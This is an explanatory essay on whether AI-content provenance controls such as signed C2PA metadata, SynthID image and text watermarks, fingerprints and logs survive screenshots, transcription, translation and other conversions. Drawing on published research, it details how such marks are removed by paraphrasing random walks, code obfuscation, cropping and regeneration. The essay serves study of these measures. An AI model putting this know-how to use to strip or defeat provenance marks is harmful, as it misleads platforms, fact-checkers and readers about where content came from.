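# Whether technical controls on AI outputs survive conversion to another medium

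## Output controls and what conversion does to them

An output control is a technical measure meant to govern content that an AI system has generated. Companies that run AI systems use three kinds. A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign that content came from an AI system, and it discloses that origin to readers, platforms and fact-checkers who have the right tool. A usage restriction limits what people may do with an output, and the usual example is a contract term against using it to train a competing model. A content filter is software that blocks content its operator judges forbidden, either as the model generates it or when someone uploads it to a platform.

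People screenshot pictures, film screens, print essays, read them aloud and translate them into French, mostly without thinking about output controls. Some of these conversions keep the content in the same medium. Others, called modality conversions, move it from one medium to another, such as from text to speech or from image to text. A control can survive one conversion intact and be lost in another, depending mainly on where the control resides.

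### Where a control can reside

A digital picture, recording or document has layers. The outermost is the file, a string of bytes with room for notes beside the content. Signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of origin, is attached at this layer. Inside the file is the signal, meaning the pixels of an image or the samples of a recording. The signal can carry a watermark, a faint pattern that a detector with the right key can find. Text has another layer, the wording, which stays the same in any typeface and whether the text is printed or read aloud. The choice of words can also carry a watermark. The meaning lies beneath the wording, and a faithful translation preserves it.

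Inner layers of a document, such as its wording, outlast outer ones, such as its bytes. Saving a document in another format can change its bytes without changing its wording, whereas any change to the wording also changes the bytes.

A provider can also leave the content unchanged and keep a record of it, either a log of generated text or a database of fingerprints, which are compact descriptions that let software recognise altered copies. Conversion can't remove the record, because it is stored separately from the content. But someone with a converted copy still has to match it to the record using some layer of the content, which may be the exact bytes, the look of a picture, the words, or the meaning. Matching works only as well as the conversion preserves that layer.

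Filters and usage restrictions fit this scheme less neatly. A filter that compares uploads with a fingerprint database works on the signal, while one that classifies passages by topic works on the meaning. Conversion doesn't change either filter, but it can put the content into a form the filter wasn't built to process. A machine-readable restriction in a file is lost when conversion discards the file. A contract binds the person who agreed to it, but not someone who later finds the text on a web page.

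The EU's 2026 code of practice on marking AI content suggests that providers use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging as an optional extra, according to a summary by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ adds that fingerprinting suits audio and visual content and logging suits text, but that neither is enough alone.

### Signed metadata and its two links to the content

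The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry standards group, publishes a widely used format for signed metadata called Content Credentials. Under version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), the software that makes a file first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the tool used, the edits made and the source material. One assertion must contain a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes, excluding the signed metadata itself. Changing any of the hashed bytes changes the number. The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with the signer's private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the software usually embeds in the file.

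A validator verifies the signature, recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A match shows that the manifest belongs to this file and that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. The check shows who vouches for the manifest's assertions, but not whether they are true.

The hash, which C2PA calls a hard binding, is designed to match only one file. If the image is shrunk or saved at lower quality, the check fails even if the manifest is still attached. Programs often leave the manifest out when they make the new copy.

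For such cases the specification has a looser link, the soft binding, which depends on the content and not on its bytes. It is either a fingerprint or a watermark. A manifest may have only one hard binding but any number of soft ones, and if a copy of the manifest sits in an online repository, a soft binding can reunite it with a picture that has lost its own. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, describe how this works in a browser:

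1. An extension meets an image without metadata, detects a watermark in it and reads out an identifier.
2. It looks the identifier up in a shared registry, which returns the address of a repository.
3. It fetches the manifest from there.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the image on the page and compares it with the fingerprint stored in the manifest.
5. If they agree, it displays the credentials beside the image.

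The fourth step guards against forgers, since anyone able to read a watermark from one picture may also be able to copy it into another. The watermark has to carry an identifier because it has no room for the manifest. TrustMark, which the same authors developed, hides a 100-bit message and uses 28 of those bits to correct up to four wrong ones. The remaining 72 bits allow 2⁷² identifiers, enough to give each picture its own, but they are far too few to hold a description of the picture.

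### Fingerprints and logs

An ordinary hash doesn't work as a fingerprint for images because it changes with every resave. Collomosse and Parsons trained a neural network to give a picture the same fingerprint after it is resized or recompressed, but a different one after an edit to what it shows. A search finds the stored fingerprints nearest to that of a query image, and a second network compares each candidate with the query image to remove false matches. Adobe, where both authors work, applies the method to many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator.

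Nothing in a picture without metadata shows whether the metadata was lost or never existed, so a browser relying on fingerprints alone would have to look up every such picture on every page. This would be slow and would also reveal to the database's owner what people are looking at. A watermark solves this by showing which pictures are worth looking up.

For text, the equivalent is a growing log of everything the model has written. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out the drawback that the provider must store all its users' interactions and give the matching software access to them.

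### How an image watermark works

Google marks its AI-generated images with a system called SynthID-Image. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHID-IMAGE*, describe it as a pair of neural networks. An encoder *f* takes a finished picture *x* and returns a nearly identical one, *f(x)*. A detector *g* takes any picture and decides whether the mark is there. The engineers train the pair together to minimise, averaged over many pictures and many random alterations *τ*,

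ℓ( g(τ(f(x))), +1 ) + ℓ( g(τ(x)), −1 ),  subject to  d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes the pair for missing a mark in an altered picture, and the second for finding one in an unmarked picture. The constraint keeps the perceptible difference *d* between the original and marked pictures below a small limit ε. A larger ε allows a sturdier mark, but people may start to notice it.

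After training, the engineers run the detector on a large collection of unmarked pictures and set its threshold so that it flags only a tiny share of them, called the false positive rate. The same threshold has to work for cropped, compressed and untouched pictures, because in practice the detector has no information about how a picture was altered. Gowal and colleagues complain that earlier work ignored this and so overstated how robust its methods were.

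Durability depends almost entirely on the choice of *τ*. Gowal and colleagues chose theirs by hand, using changes such as compression, resizing, small rotations and photo filters, all of which leave the picture recognisably the same. The training helps against other alterations only by luck. A pencil redrawing, for example, keeps none of the pixels that the encoder adjusted.

### How a text watermark works

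SynthID-Text, a scheme that Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, watermarks text through the choice of words. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text keeps the probabilities but replaces the source of randomness with one that someone with the key can reconstruct later.

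Take the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and…", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Either "grey" or "overcast" would do next, and few readers would care which. Counting each word as one token, SynthID-Text proceeds like this:

1. It combines the last four tokens, "today was cold and", with a secret key and hashes them into a seed.
2. From the seed it gives every word in the vocabulary a row of scores, each 0 or 1. Suppose that "grey" gets 0 and 1, "overcast" 1 and 1, and "wet" 1 and 0.
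3. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, say "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "wet", and pairs them off.
4. In the first round the first score decides. "Overcast" beats "grey" in one pair and "wet" beats "grey" in the other.
5. In the second round the second score decides, and "overcast" beats "wet". The model writes "overcast".

The next word gets a new seed, from "was cold and overcast", which produces a new set of scores, so the scheme doesn't consistently favour any word. With two contestants in each match, the probabilities averaged over all seeds exactly match the model's original ones. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament with 30 rounds would need about a billion entrants, but a vectorised calculation avoids drawing them.

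A detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the seed at each position, looks up the scores of the word that actually stands there, and takes the average over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

Score = (1 / mT) · Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ),

where *rₜ* is the seed at position *t*. Ordinary text averages about one half, since the scores are coin flips to anyone who wrote without the key. Marked text averages somewhat more. The excess per word is small, which is why detection improves with length. It also depends on the model having had a choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", as Anthropic observes, only one word is right, and the watermark has nothing to work with.

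Because the mark uses a four-token window, replacing "cold" with "chilly" gives the detector the wrong score for that word and the wrong seed for each of the next four tokens. One substitution therefore ruins the evidence at five positions but leaves the rest of the article intact, and scattered edits weaken the mark roughly in proportion to their number. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing by another language model also weakens the mark, but note that it usually changes the text a good deal.

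### Kinds of conversion and kinds of user

Re-encoding makes a new file in the same medium, such as a compressed copy, a screenshot of a picture or a recording of a recording. It replaces the bytes and disturbs the signal. A wording-preserving conversion, such as reading text aloud or scanning a page, discards the signal but keeps the exact words. A meaning-preserving conversion, such as paraphrasing, translating or describing a picture, keeps only the meaning.

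C2PA's category of non-editorial transformations covers much more than the changes of format that soft bindings suit. The specification separates editorial transformations, which alter meaning or intent, from non-editorial ones such as rescaling. A faithful translation alters neither meaning nor intent, so by that definition it is non-editorial too. Yet it keeps none of the original bytes or wording, which leaves nothing for a soft binding to match.

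The user's intention matters as much as the type of conversion. Most marks that disappear do so by accident, when someone takes a screenshot or a platform routinely strips metadata. The right measure for accidental removal is the average, meaning the share of ordinary conversions that leave the mark readable. A determined user can choose the one conversion that removes the mark, so only the worst case counts. Gowal and colleagues train for the average case. They call the worst-case problem largely unsolved, and there they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive rather than impossible. A test result is nearly meaningless unless it specifies which kind of user it covers.

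### The precedent of copy protection

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that restricts how people access or copy digital works. Typically, a publisher encrypts a film or song, and only licensed players can decrypt it, under the licence's conditions.

The analog hole is the gap in protection that opens when a film is played. A film has to reach its audience as light and sound, which encryption cannot protect, so a camera and a microphone can record it without its digital protection. In 2009 the Motion Picture Association of America itself recommended that teachers film a screen instead of breaking the encryption on a DVD.

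Anti-circumvention law makes it illegal to bypass technical protection or to supply tools for doing so. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which dates from 1998, is the best-known example. The European Union adopted its own version in 2001.

AI companies are in roughly the same position as the film and record companies were. They attach technical controls to material that people must be able to see, hear or read, and they lose control of that material once somebody does. Lawmakers are again responding by banning the removal of these controls. The quarter-century of experience with DRM is the closest thing to a long-run trial of this approach.

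The comparison is limited mainly because DRM and provenance marks fail differently. DRM was meant to prevent copying, so it could be defeated by one unprotected copy of a film, which could supply everybody who wanted it. A provenance mark does not prevent copying but has to be present in every copy, and stripping it from one picture leaves the marks on other copies intact. However, people who have never heard of the mark can remove it by accident when they take a screenshot. The loss is also harder to notice, because an AI-written article without its mark looks like any article that never had one, while a pirated film is still recognisable as that film.

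The analog hole also affects watermarks differently from encryption. Encryption ends at the screen, but a watermark in the pixels or words is copied with the content and may still be readable in the recording. Signed metadata has the same weakness as encryption because the recording does not copy it.

### One article, six conversions

Suppose the owner of a news site asks a chatbot for an 800-word article. The provider uses a key to choose words that form a watermark, attaches a signed manifest to the document file, and logs the text.

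When the owner pastes the article into the site's editor, the manifest stays behind with the file. C2PA's format has a plain-text variant that stores the manifest as invisible characters. These might be copied too if the editor doesn't remove them, but the hash would fail after the first edit, even a corrected comma. Pasting leaves the wording intact, so the log still holds an exact match. Anthropic's text watermark travels with copied text for the same reason, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

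When a reader takes a screenshot of the page, the text gains a signal layer, but its pixels contain no watermark because nobody put one there. The phone could sign its own manifest certifying that it took a screenshot on a certain date, but that would not show whether an AI wrote the text. A human can still read all the words, but a text detector cannot use them until they are converted back into characters.

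Optical character recognition turns a screenshot back into usable text. Each misread word removes five positions of evidence, but a clean screenshot produces few misread words. A search of the log can still find a match if it tolerates small differences.

Next, someone reads the text aloud and records it. The recording keeps every word, but neither the text detector nor the log can work directly on audio. Audio can also carry its own watermark. If a speech generator reads the text, its provider may add one, but it identifies the voice as synthetic regardless of who wrote the words.

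Transcription discards the sound, along with any mark in it, and turns the wording back into text. The damage is probably a little worse than from scanning. Speech has no commas, so the transcriber has to guess them, and language models generally treat punctuation marks as tokens. A misplaced comma therefore changes the seeds for the tokens that follow, even though no listener would notice it.

Translation into Spanish then removes the original wording, including the keyed word choices, so a log that is searched for matching words returns nothing. The provider could in principle search its log by meaning, but the search might match every other article about the same event. A filter that classifies subject matter could still work if its operator had trained it on Spanish. The Spanish text may also carry a new watermark. Anthropic explains that Claude's translations have a watermark because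 Claude chooses every word, and that the watermark would be the same if a person had written the original. A journalist's own article can therefore gain a watermark in translation, and a chatbot's article can lose its watermark if a person translates it.

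## What the mathematics says about marks after conversion

A mark survives a conversion only if it is in something the conversion keeps. The news article lost its watermark in translation because the watermark was in the wording, which translation replaces. A stronger watermark in the wording would also have been lost.

Marked content depends on the provider's secret key. With a different key, the model would have chosen different words, or the encoder different pixels. A detector tests for that dependence. If a conversion produces output that would have been the same under any key, the detector reports a mark no more often than its false positive rate. Most proofs that a watermark must fail show that some series of changes removes the dependence completely. Ordinary conversions often remove only part of it, so some evidence of the mark remains.

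### How a text watermark fades

This calculation uses illustrative numbers and a simple text watermark. At every position, the watermark uses the key and the four preceding words to split the vocabulary into two equal halves. The model is made more likely to choose a word from one of them, the favoured half, and the detector counts a hit for each word that falls in the favoured half for its position. SynthID-Text computes a finer score but has the same four-token window.

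In 400 words written without the key, chance alone produces about 200 hits, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. Suppose that a marked text has 300. The usual score counts standard deviations above chance:

z = (K − mγ) / √(mγ(1 − γ)),

where *K* is the number of hits, *m* the number of words scored and *γ* the share of hits that chance would produce. Here *z* is (300 − 200)/10 = 10. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disappearing Ink*, a study of watermarks in program code, treat a score above 4 or 5 as strong evidence of a mark. An unmarked text gets above 4 about once in 30,000 tries.

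If someone rewrites the text and each word independently survives with probability *p*, a hit carries over only when the word and the four before it all survive, which has probability *p*⁵. Otherwise, the detector checks the word against the wrong half of the vocabulary and scores a hit half the time, as it would on unmarked text. The 100 excess hits therefore fall to 100 × *p*⁵.

| Chance that each word survives | Excess hits left, out of 100 | Score for 400 words | Length needed for a score of 4 |
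|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 64 words |
| 0.9 | 59 | 5.9 | about 180 words |
| 0.8 | 33 | 3.3 | about 600 words |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | about 65,500 words |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no length is enough |

At 0.8, about a third of the excess remains and the score drops below the threshold. A somewhat longer article would still score above it, because the excess grows in proportion to length while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. At 0.5, the text would have to be as long as a novel to be detected. A speech transcript with 98% of its words correct would keep a score of 9, while a translation belongs in the bottom row.

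The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each word survives independently of the others. Suppose an editor rewrites one block of 80 words and leaves the other 320 alone. The share of surviving words is again 0.8, but the edit spoils only the 80 positions in the block and the four after it, so the score is 7.9 rather than 3.3. The percentage of words changed is therefore a poor guide to how well the mark survives, since light edits in every sentence weaken it far more than a new introduction does.

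### *Watermarks in the Sand*

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no watermark design can withstand a determined user. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse, and weak if it resists only some specified set of changes.

They start from the premise that the attacker doesn't need to keep the content. A student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay, for example, is happy with any essay that would get the same grade. So they measure the quality of an output *y* as a response to the prompt *x* by a score *Q(x, y)* from 0 to 1, and give the attacker two oracles, which are black boxes that each answer a certain kind of query.

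- The quality oracle returns *Q(x, y)* for any output the attacker submits.
- The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to an output. With some minimum probability, ε_pert, the new version is at least as good as the old one.

The attacker repeatedly applies the perturbation oracle and keeps a change only if the quality oracle rates the result at least as high as the original output. This is a random walk among good responses to the prompt. The proof requires that every good response be reachable from every other one and that the walk not be locked into a fixed cycle. Standard theory then guarantees that after enough steps the walk's position no longer depends on where it started. The perturbation oracle has no access to the key, so the final output doesn't depend on the key either, and the detector flags it no more often than its false positive rate, ε_pos.

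In the main version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − ε_pos)/2 and needs at most on the order of t_max/ε_pert calls to the perturbation oracle, where t_max is the mixing time, the number of steps before the walk's position barely depends on where it started. If the detector's false positive rate, ε_pos, were one in ten, the attacker would remove the mark about 45% of the time. The probability is halved because this version assumes good connections only among responses of at least median quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which re-examines the result, restates an extended version that replaces the median with an adjustable percentile. In that version, the probability of success can come arbitrarily close to 1 − ε_pos.

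The theorem's assumptions favor the defender. The key is secret, the detector may have access to the original prompt, and the designer may change the model's internals. The attacker can only query the marked model from outside and may have only weaker models of their own.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues also built the attack and ran it on three text watermarks, using 200-token continuations of news articles. Average detection scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the marked originals on a scale from −1 to 1 and gave them average scores between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. The model that made the changes was far weaker than the one that wrote the texts. When the weaker model wrote 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked version every time, so the attack's repeated quality checks mattered.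 The attack also defeated two image watermarks. However, the quality averages for text cover only the attacks that succeeded, and the attackers stopped once the average text passed a lenient test, one that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts.

The theorem applies less directly to conversions than its title suggests. A translator or narrator wants to keep the content, but the random walk can end at a different essay, and Zhang, Edelman and colleagues say plainly that it does not preserve meaning. The result rules out a mark that holds against someone who needs only some answer, but leaves open whether a mark could hold against someone who needs the same answer in another form.

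### Whether attackers have the two oracles

A quality oracle is plausible for essays and pictures because checking work is usually easier than producing it. A model good enough to write an essay should be able to grade one, so the marked model could itself be the grader.

Program code is a harder case because, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out, a grader would have to establish whether an altered program still does what the prompt asked, and no algorithm can do this in general. Even for the prompt "Generate a program that halts", the grader would have to solve the halting problem. Logicians proved long ago that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Limited graders can exist, but they take a lot of computing time. One system for evaluating code allows an hour per task just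 to generate test inputs, even though it is given a correct solution to start with.

This objection to the theorem is sound, but it offers code watermarks very little protection. An attacker has one particular program, not all possible programs, and some changes, such as renaming a variable, can't affect what it does. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore drop the quality oracle and restrict the walk to changes that preserve behaviour by construction. Programmers already have tools called obfuscators that make such changes automatically to hide how their code works.

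Their own theorem covers watermarks that, like SynthID-Text, depend on short runs of tokens. It needs one assumption, which is that the detector flags the same share of the programs such changes can produce from a given program as it flags of code in general. They call this distribution consistency. If it holds, the detector misses a share 1 − ε_pos of the altered programs. To test the assumption, they took 1,620 strongly marked Python programs, ran 30 random walks from each and compared the resulting scores with those of ordinary code. In 96% of cases a statistical test found no significant difference. The test would reject about 5% of cases even if the assumption were perfectly true, so this is about the best result it could give, but 30 samples per program could easily miss a faint remnant of the mark.

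Zhang, Li and colleagues tested three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, with two models, two programming languages and four obfuscators. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked item scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Of 1,280 results after obfuscation, all but nine lay between 0.4 and 0.6. In the illustrative calculation, shortening the window from five tokens to two would raise the score at *p* = 0.8 from 3.3 to 6.4. It made no difference in these tests, because obfuscation breaks up even very short runs of tokens.

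They suggest moving the mark to a layer that obfuscators don't change, such as the choice between two library functions that do the same job. They sketch this scheme but don't test it. It follows the principle exactly, and it would fail once obfuscators began swapping the functions.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues defend the perturbation oracle differently. They concede that it can't exist where only one answer is right, as with a system of equations whose solution must appear in a prescribed format. But they argue that no watermark can exist there either, because marking and removal both require a choice between acceptable outputs. Tests on code show how much a watermark depends on that choice. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that, before any attack, SynthID-Text's average AUROC on code rose from 0.56 to 0.91 as they increased the randomness of the model's choices.

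The argument shows that many good answers exist wherever a mark does, but not that they are connected by small steps in which every intermediate version passes the quality check. Changing one word of a sonnet, for example, usually spoils the rhyme or the metre, even if thousands of other good sonnets on the same subject exist. The theorem assumes that the connections exist and gives no value for t_max, which could be large enough to make the attack pointless for some kinds of content.

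Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect better models to help attackers. They imagine a prompt with so many extra conditions that only one good answer meets them all. A model able to follow that prompt would have no freedom to embed a mark in its answer. They offer this only as intuition, and models in November 2023 couldn't follow such conditions.

A related theorem in *CLUE-MARK* (2024), which proposes a watermark for image generators, needs no random walk. It shows that no scheme can have four properties at once:

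- soundness, which means that the detector doesn't flag unmarked content;
- completeness, which means that it does flag marked content;
- undetectability, which means that nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked from unmarked images;
- perfect robustness, which means that any change that leaves an image's quality the same also leaves the detector's verdict the same.

If marks are undetectable, a picture marked with one key is as good as a picture marked with another. Replacing the first with the second leaves quality unchanged, so a perfectly robust detector for the first key would have to accept the second picture, which never carried that key's mark. This argument, like the one in *Watermarks in the Sand*, depends on defining robustness by quality, so it covers swapping one picture for another, which few people would call conversion.

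### When half the symbols change

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of quality and calculates how much change it takes to remove a mark. Three of the researchers had worked on the earlier theorem, which shows only that a mark eventually disappears. The paper considers watermarks that hide a codeword, a string of symbols from an alphabet of *q* characters. The detector must recognise the codeword after tampering and ignore strings unrelated to the key.

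No such scheme can tolerate independent corruption of more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of its symbols, where q is the size of its alphabet. With a two-symbol alphabet, the limit is half.

The proof starts by replacing every symbol with one drawn at random from the alphabet. On average, a share 1/q of the symbols stay the same by chance and 1 − 1/q change. The result is a completely random string with no trace of the codeword. The detector would have to flag this string to recognise tampering, and leave it unflagged to ignore unrelated strings. Relaxing the standard hardly helps, because a detector that may wrongly flag half of all unrelated strings still misses about half of the tampered ones.

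The limit is also exact, because Francati and colleagues describe a code that works at any lower rate of corruption. Its key is itself the codeword, and the decoder counts how many symbols differ. A mark can survive some changes to more than half the symbols. For example, flipping every bit of a codeword produces its complement, which a detector could easily look for. But no code can guarantee that a mark survives all independent corruption at that rate.

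The text calculation can serve as an analogy. The marked text had 300 hits out of 400, so a quarter of its positions were misses before any rewriting. After rewriting, the share of misses is about 42% at *p* = 0.8 and 49% at *p* = 0.5, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Francati and colleagues tested a watermark that Gunn, Zhao and Song published in 2025, one of the leading designs with a cryptographic basis, to see whether real pictures ever reach the limit. Stable Diffusion, the type of image generator they used, starts from a grid of random numbers called the latent. The watermark sets the signs of 16,384 of these numbers according to a secret codeword. Software looks for the mark by running the generator approximately backwards, from picture to latent, and checking the signs. About 10% of the signs come out wrong even in an untouched picture, and error correction makes up for them.

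Noise, blur and colour changes never pushed the error rate above 26%, even when they visibly damaged the picture. Heavy JPEG compression raised it to 32%, which error correction reduced to 10%. The mark survived all of these changes. Trimming a narrow border and resizing the picture to its original dimensions raised the error rate to close to 50% in more than a thousand cases, and the decoder failed every time. In one example the picture looked the same as before, but 48.07% of the signs had flipped, and error correction raised the figure to 48.96%.

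Francati and colleagues explain that blur and compression disturb the pixels but leave the grid in place, whereas cropping and resizing make the software describe the same scene on a shifted grid. They acknowledge that this shift isn't the independent corruption in their theorem. The failures they measured were also failures of the decoder, which tries to recover the whole codeword. The scheme has a separate detector that only decides whether a mark is present, and they describe it as more reliable. Nearly all of the picture also remains after a crop, so a detector that first found the right alignment might read the signs again, which would be impossible if the information were gone.

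So the experiment is mainly evidence about one design. The result is still troubling because people crop pictures every day without meaning to remove a mark, and the same scheme had withstood much harsher treatment.

### Marks in the meaning

Cropping only shifts the grid. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (Jeon, Lee and Lim, 2026) highlights regeneration, a more drastic threat that arises naturally for AI content. A model makes a new version of the same picture, which keeps the content but weakens or removes the hidden signal. By the principle, a mark must be in the content to survive regeneration.

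*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) puts the mark in the choices that a prompt leaves to the model, just as a text watermark can use the model's choice of words. For example, a prompt for two women with umbrellas leaves open the faces, the street and the composition, so an image model given that prompt twice will return two different scenes.

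How much room there is depends on how different the scenes are. Yossef and colleagues call the measure semantic entropy:

H = −log Pr[ d(X, X′) ≤ ε ].

*X* and *X′* are two independent images for the same prompt, *d* is the distance between them according to an encoder (a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it), and ε is the distance below which two pictures count as the same. If nearly every pair counts as the same, *H* is close to zero and there is nothing to mark. *H* depends heavily on the encoder. With the widely used encoder CLIP, which captures the general subject of a picture, *H* was 0.001 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so practically all images for a prompt counted as the same. With an encoder that Yossef and colleagues trained to tell such images apart, *H* was 1.345, so only about a quarter of pairs counted as the same.

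To mark a picture, the system generates *N* candidates for the prompt. The encoder describes each one, and a hash function sorts the descriptions into regions of similar content. The secret key assigns every region a score between 0 and 1, and the system returns a candidate from a high-scoring region. A correction for regions with several candidates gives each candidate the same chance of selection, averaged over all possible keys, so the mark doesn't change the mix of pictures. The detection software needs only the encoder and the key to find a picture's region and look up its score.

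The method never touches the inside of the image model, and that imposes a ceiling. For a single picture, the true positive rate, meaning the share of marked pictures that the detector catches, obeys

TPR ≤ N × FPR,

where FPR is the false positive rate. The reason is simple. The returned picture can trigger the detector only if at least one of the *N* candidates would have, and each candidate is an ordinary, unaltered picture that does so with probability FPR. With 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can't catch more than 32% of marked pictures. To catch half of them with one false alarm in a million, the provider would have to generate 500,000 candidates for every picture it released.

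Combining evidence from several pictures makes detection more reliable, however. With 32 candidates, Yossef and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.920 for one image and 1.000 for ten. They therefore intend the method for batches from a common source, such as the pictures on one social media profile. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 92% of batches in which all ten pictures were marked, but only 61% of those in which five were. Three older watermarks that work inside the generator achieved an AUROC of 1.000 on single, unedited images.

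One of their experiments shows almost directly that where a mark resides determines which conversions it survives. They kept the watermark and changed only the encoder, using one that describes a picture's style and another that describes its layout. When they turned the pictures into oil paintings, watercolours and pencil sketches, 25–37% of the previously detectable marks remained detectable with the style encoder, compared with 86–94% with the layout encoder. When they instead shifted, cropped and mirrored the pictures, 56–90% remained detectable with the style encoder and 24–26% with the layout encoder.

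When edits replaced the main subject, the scene or the action, detection with 32 candidates fell to an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54, no better than chance. A mark tied to content should behave this way, but the result also shows how the method could fail. Yossef and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees only the picture can't tell which details the user asked for and which the model chose at random, and so risks spoiling the picture by changing them. This should protect an image whose details matter to the attacker, but someone who wants any picture of two women with umbrellas can accept changes to all the other details, as *Watermarks in the Sand* supposes. Yossef and colleagues ran no tests against attackers who deliberately target the encoder.

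Their tests also stay within one medium at a time. They marked sound clips, and detection from ten clips again gave an AUROC of 1.000, but only 45–61% of single-clip detections survived ordinary processing such as MP3 compression. Detecting a picture's mark from a description in words would require an encoder that assigns the description and the picture to the same region. Even a perfect encoder could use only the details that the description mentions.

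### Cost and ordinary use

The theorems establish what an attacker can do with enough time, but give little information about how much time that is. For essays, it depends on a mixing time that nobody has calculated in general. For code, Zhang, Li and colleagues estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, a segment of length *l* needs a number of random changes that grows no faster than l² ln(1/ε) + l³, where ε is how far the result may still be from complete forgetting of the original segment. An ordinary processor can make these changes for less than it costs to generate the code with a model. Cropping a picture takes almost no computation. Semantic marks shift some of the work to the provider, who in the strongest configuration generates 32 pictures to release one.

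A weak mark can still be useful. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues list several uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI-generated text out of training data and making misinformation or cheating less convenient. Whether they serve these purposes depends on what people usually do with the content, which the theorems don't take into account. Suppose people paste 90 of every 100 copies of an article unchanged and translate the other ten. A watermark in the wording is then readable in about 90 copies. If they translate 90 and paste ten, it is readable in only about ten.

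## Experiments within one medium: compression, screenshots and re-recording

In laboratory tests of re-encoding, researchers compress, screenshot or re-record marked content and count how often a detector still finds the mark. After software edits, detectors find the best current marks close to 100% of the time. Many of these marks fail under regeneration, in which a generative model produces a new version of the content.

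### Thirty edits to a picture

Google's engineers wrote a threat model for SynthID-Image, describing what attackers want, know and can do. It covers people who remove a mark and people who forge one on a picture that Google's models never made. Some attackers can only query the system, while others have its code or hold the same picture with and without the mark, which makes their task much easier. Gowal and colleagues list regeneration by another model as a threat and say that the system withstands weak, off-the-shelf versions of it, but they publish detection rates only for ordinary edits.

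That benchmark used 10,000 photographs, marked with SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partners, and with seven rival watermarks. It applied 30 edits in six groups: colour, noise, overlays such as logos, loss of quality, spatial changes such as rotation, and combinations. Anyone can make these edits with a phone or a social media app, and their strength was kept within limits at which human raters still found the picture reasonable and its content unchanged. Each edit was applied once at random strength and once at full strength. Each watermark had a single detection threshold, at which an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures were wrongly flagged after the full-strength edits.

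| Watermark | All edits, random strength | All edits, full strength | Spatial edits, random strength | Combined edits, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.98% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 84% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 68% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q | 79% | 69% | 41% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| InvisMark | 70% | 60% | 61% | 7% |

StegaStamp's detector found every mark after noise or loss of quality but only a quarter of them after spatial changes, a difference that its average hides. In the human ratings, it also left more visible traces than any other scheme, so part of its robustness comes from its marks being easier to see.

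The pictures measured 512 by 512 pixels, the size SynthID-O works at, which could have put rivals built for smaller pictures at a disadvantage. When Gowal and colleagues reran the test at each scheme's preferred size, the best rival reached 87% and SynthID-O still scored 99.98%. A more serious limitation is that the engineers who built SynthID-O also chose the edits, and they had trained it to withstand everyday changes of this sort, so the test shows that it survives changes they foresaw. The test also used only photographs, and logos, pixel art and other sparse pictures are harder to watermark well.

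VideoSeal is designed mainly for video, but Gowal and colleagues tested it on still images, where its newer version scored 99.99% after loss of quality. That score is a fair guide to how recompression affects a single frame. However, video codecs store most frames as differences from their neighbours, which can damage a faint pattern in one frame and spare it in the next. A video detector can compensate by combining evidence from hundreds of frames.

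### Screens, cameras and paper

A screenshot is a mild conversion. The device copies the displayed pixels, often at a new size, and may compress them. The clutter around the picture, such as captions, buttons and other people's comments, complicates detection. *TIACam* (2026) tests screenshots, photographed screens and photographed prints, and this clutter distinguishes the screenshots from the other two.

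A camera pointed at a screen adds perspective distortion, uneven lighting, noise and moiré, the rippling bands that appear when the screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera's. According to *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026), watermark designers now simulate these distortions during training. Some also spread the watermark's message over several regions, in case the camera captures only part of the screen.

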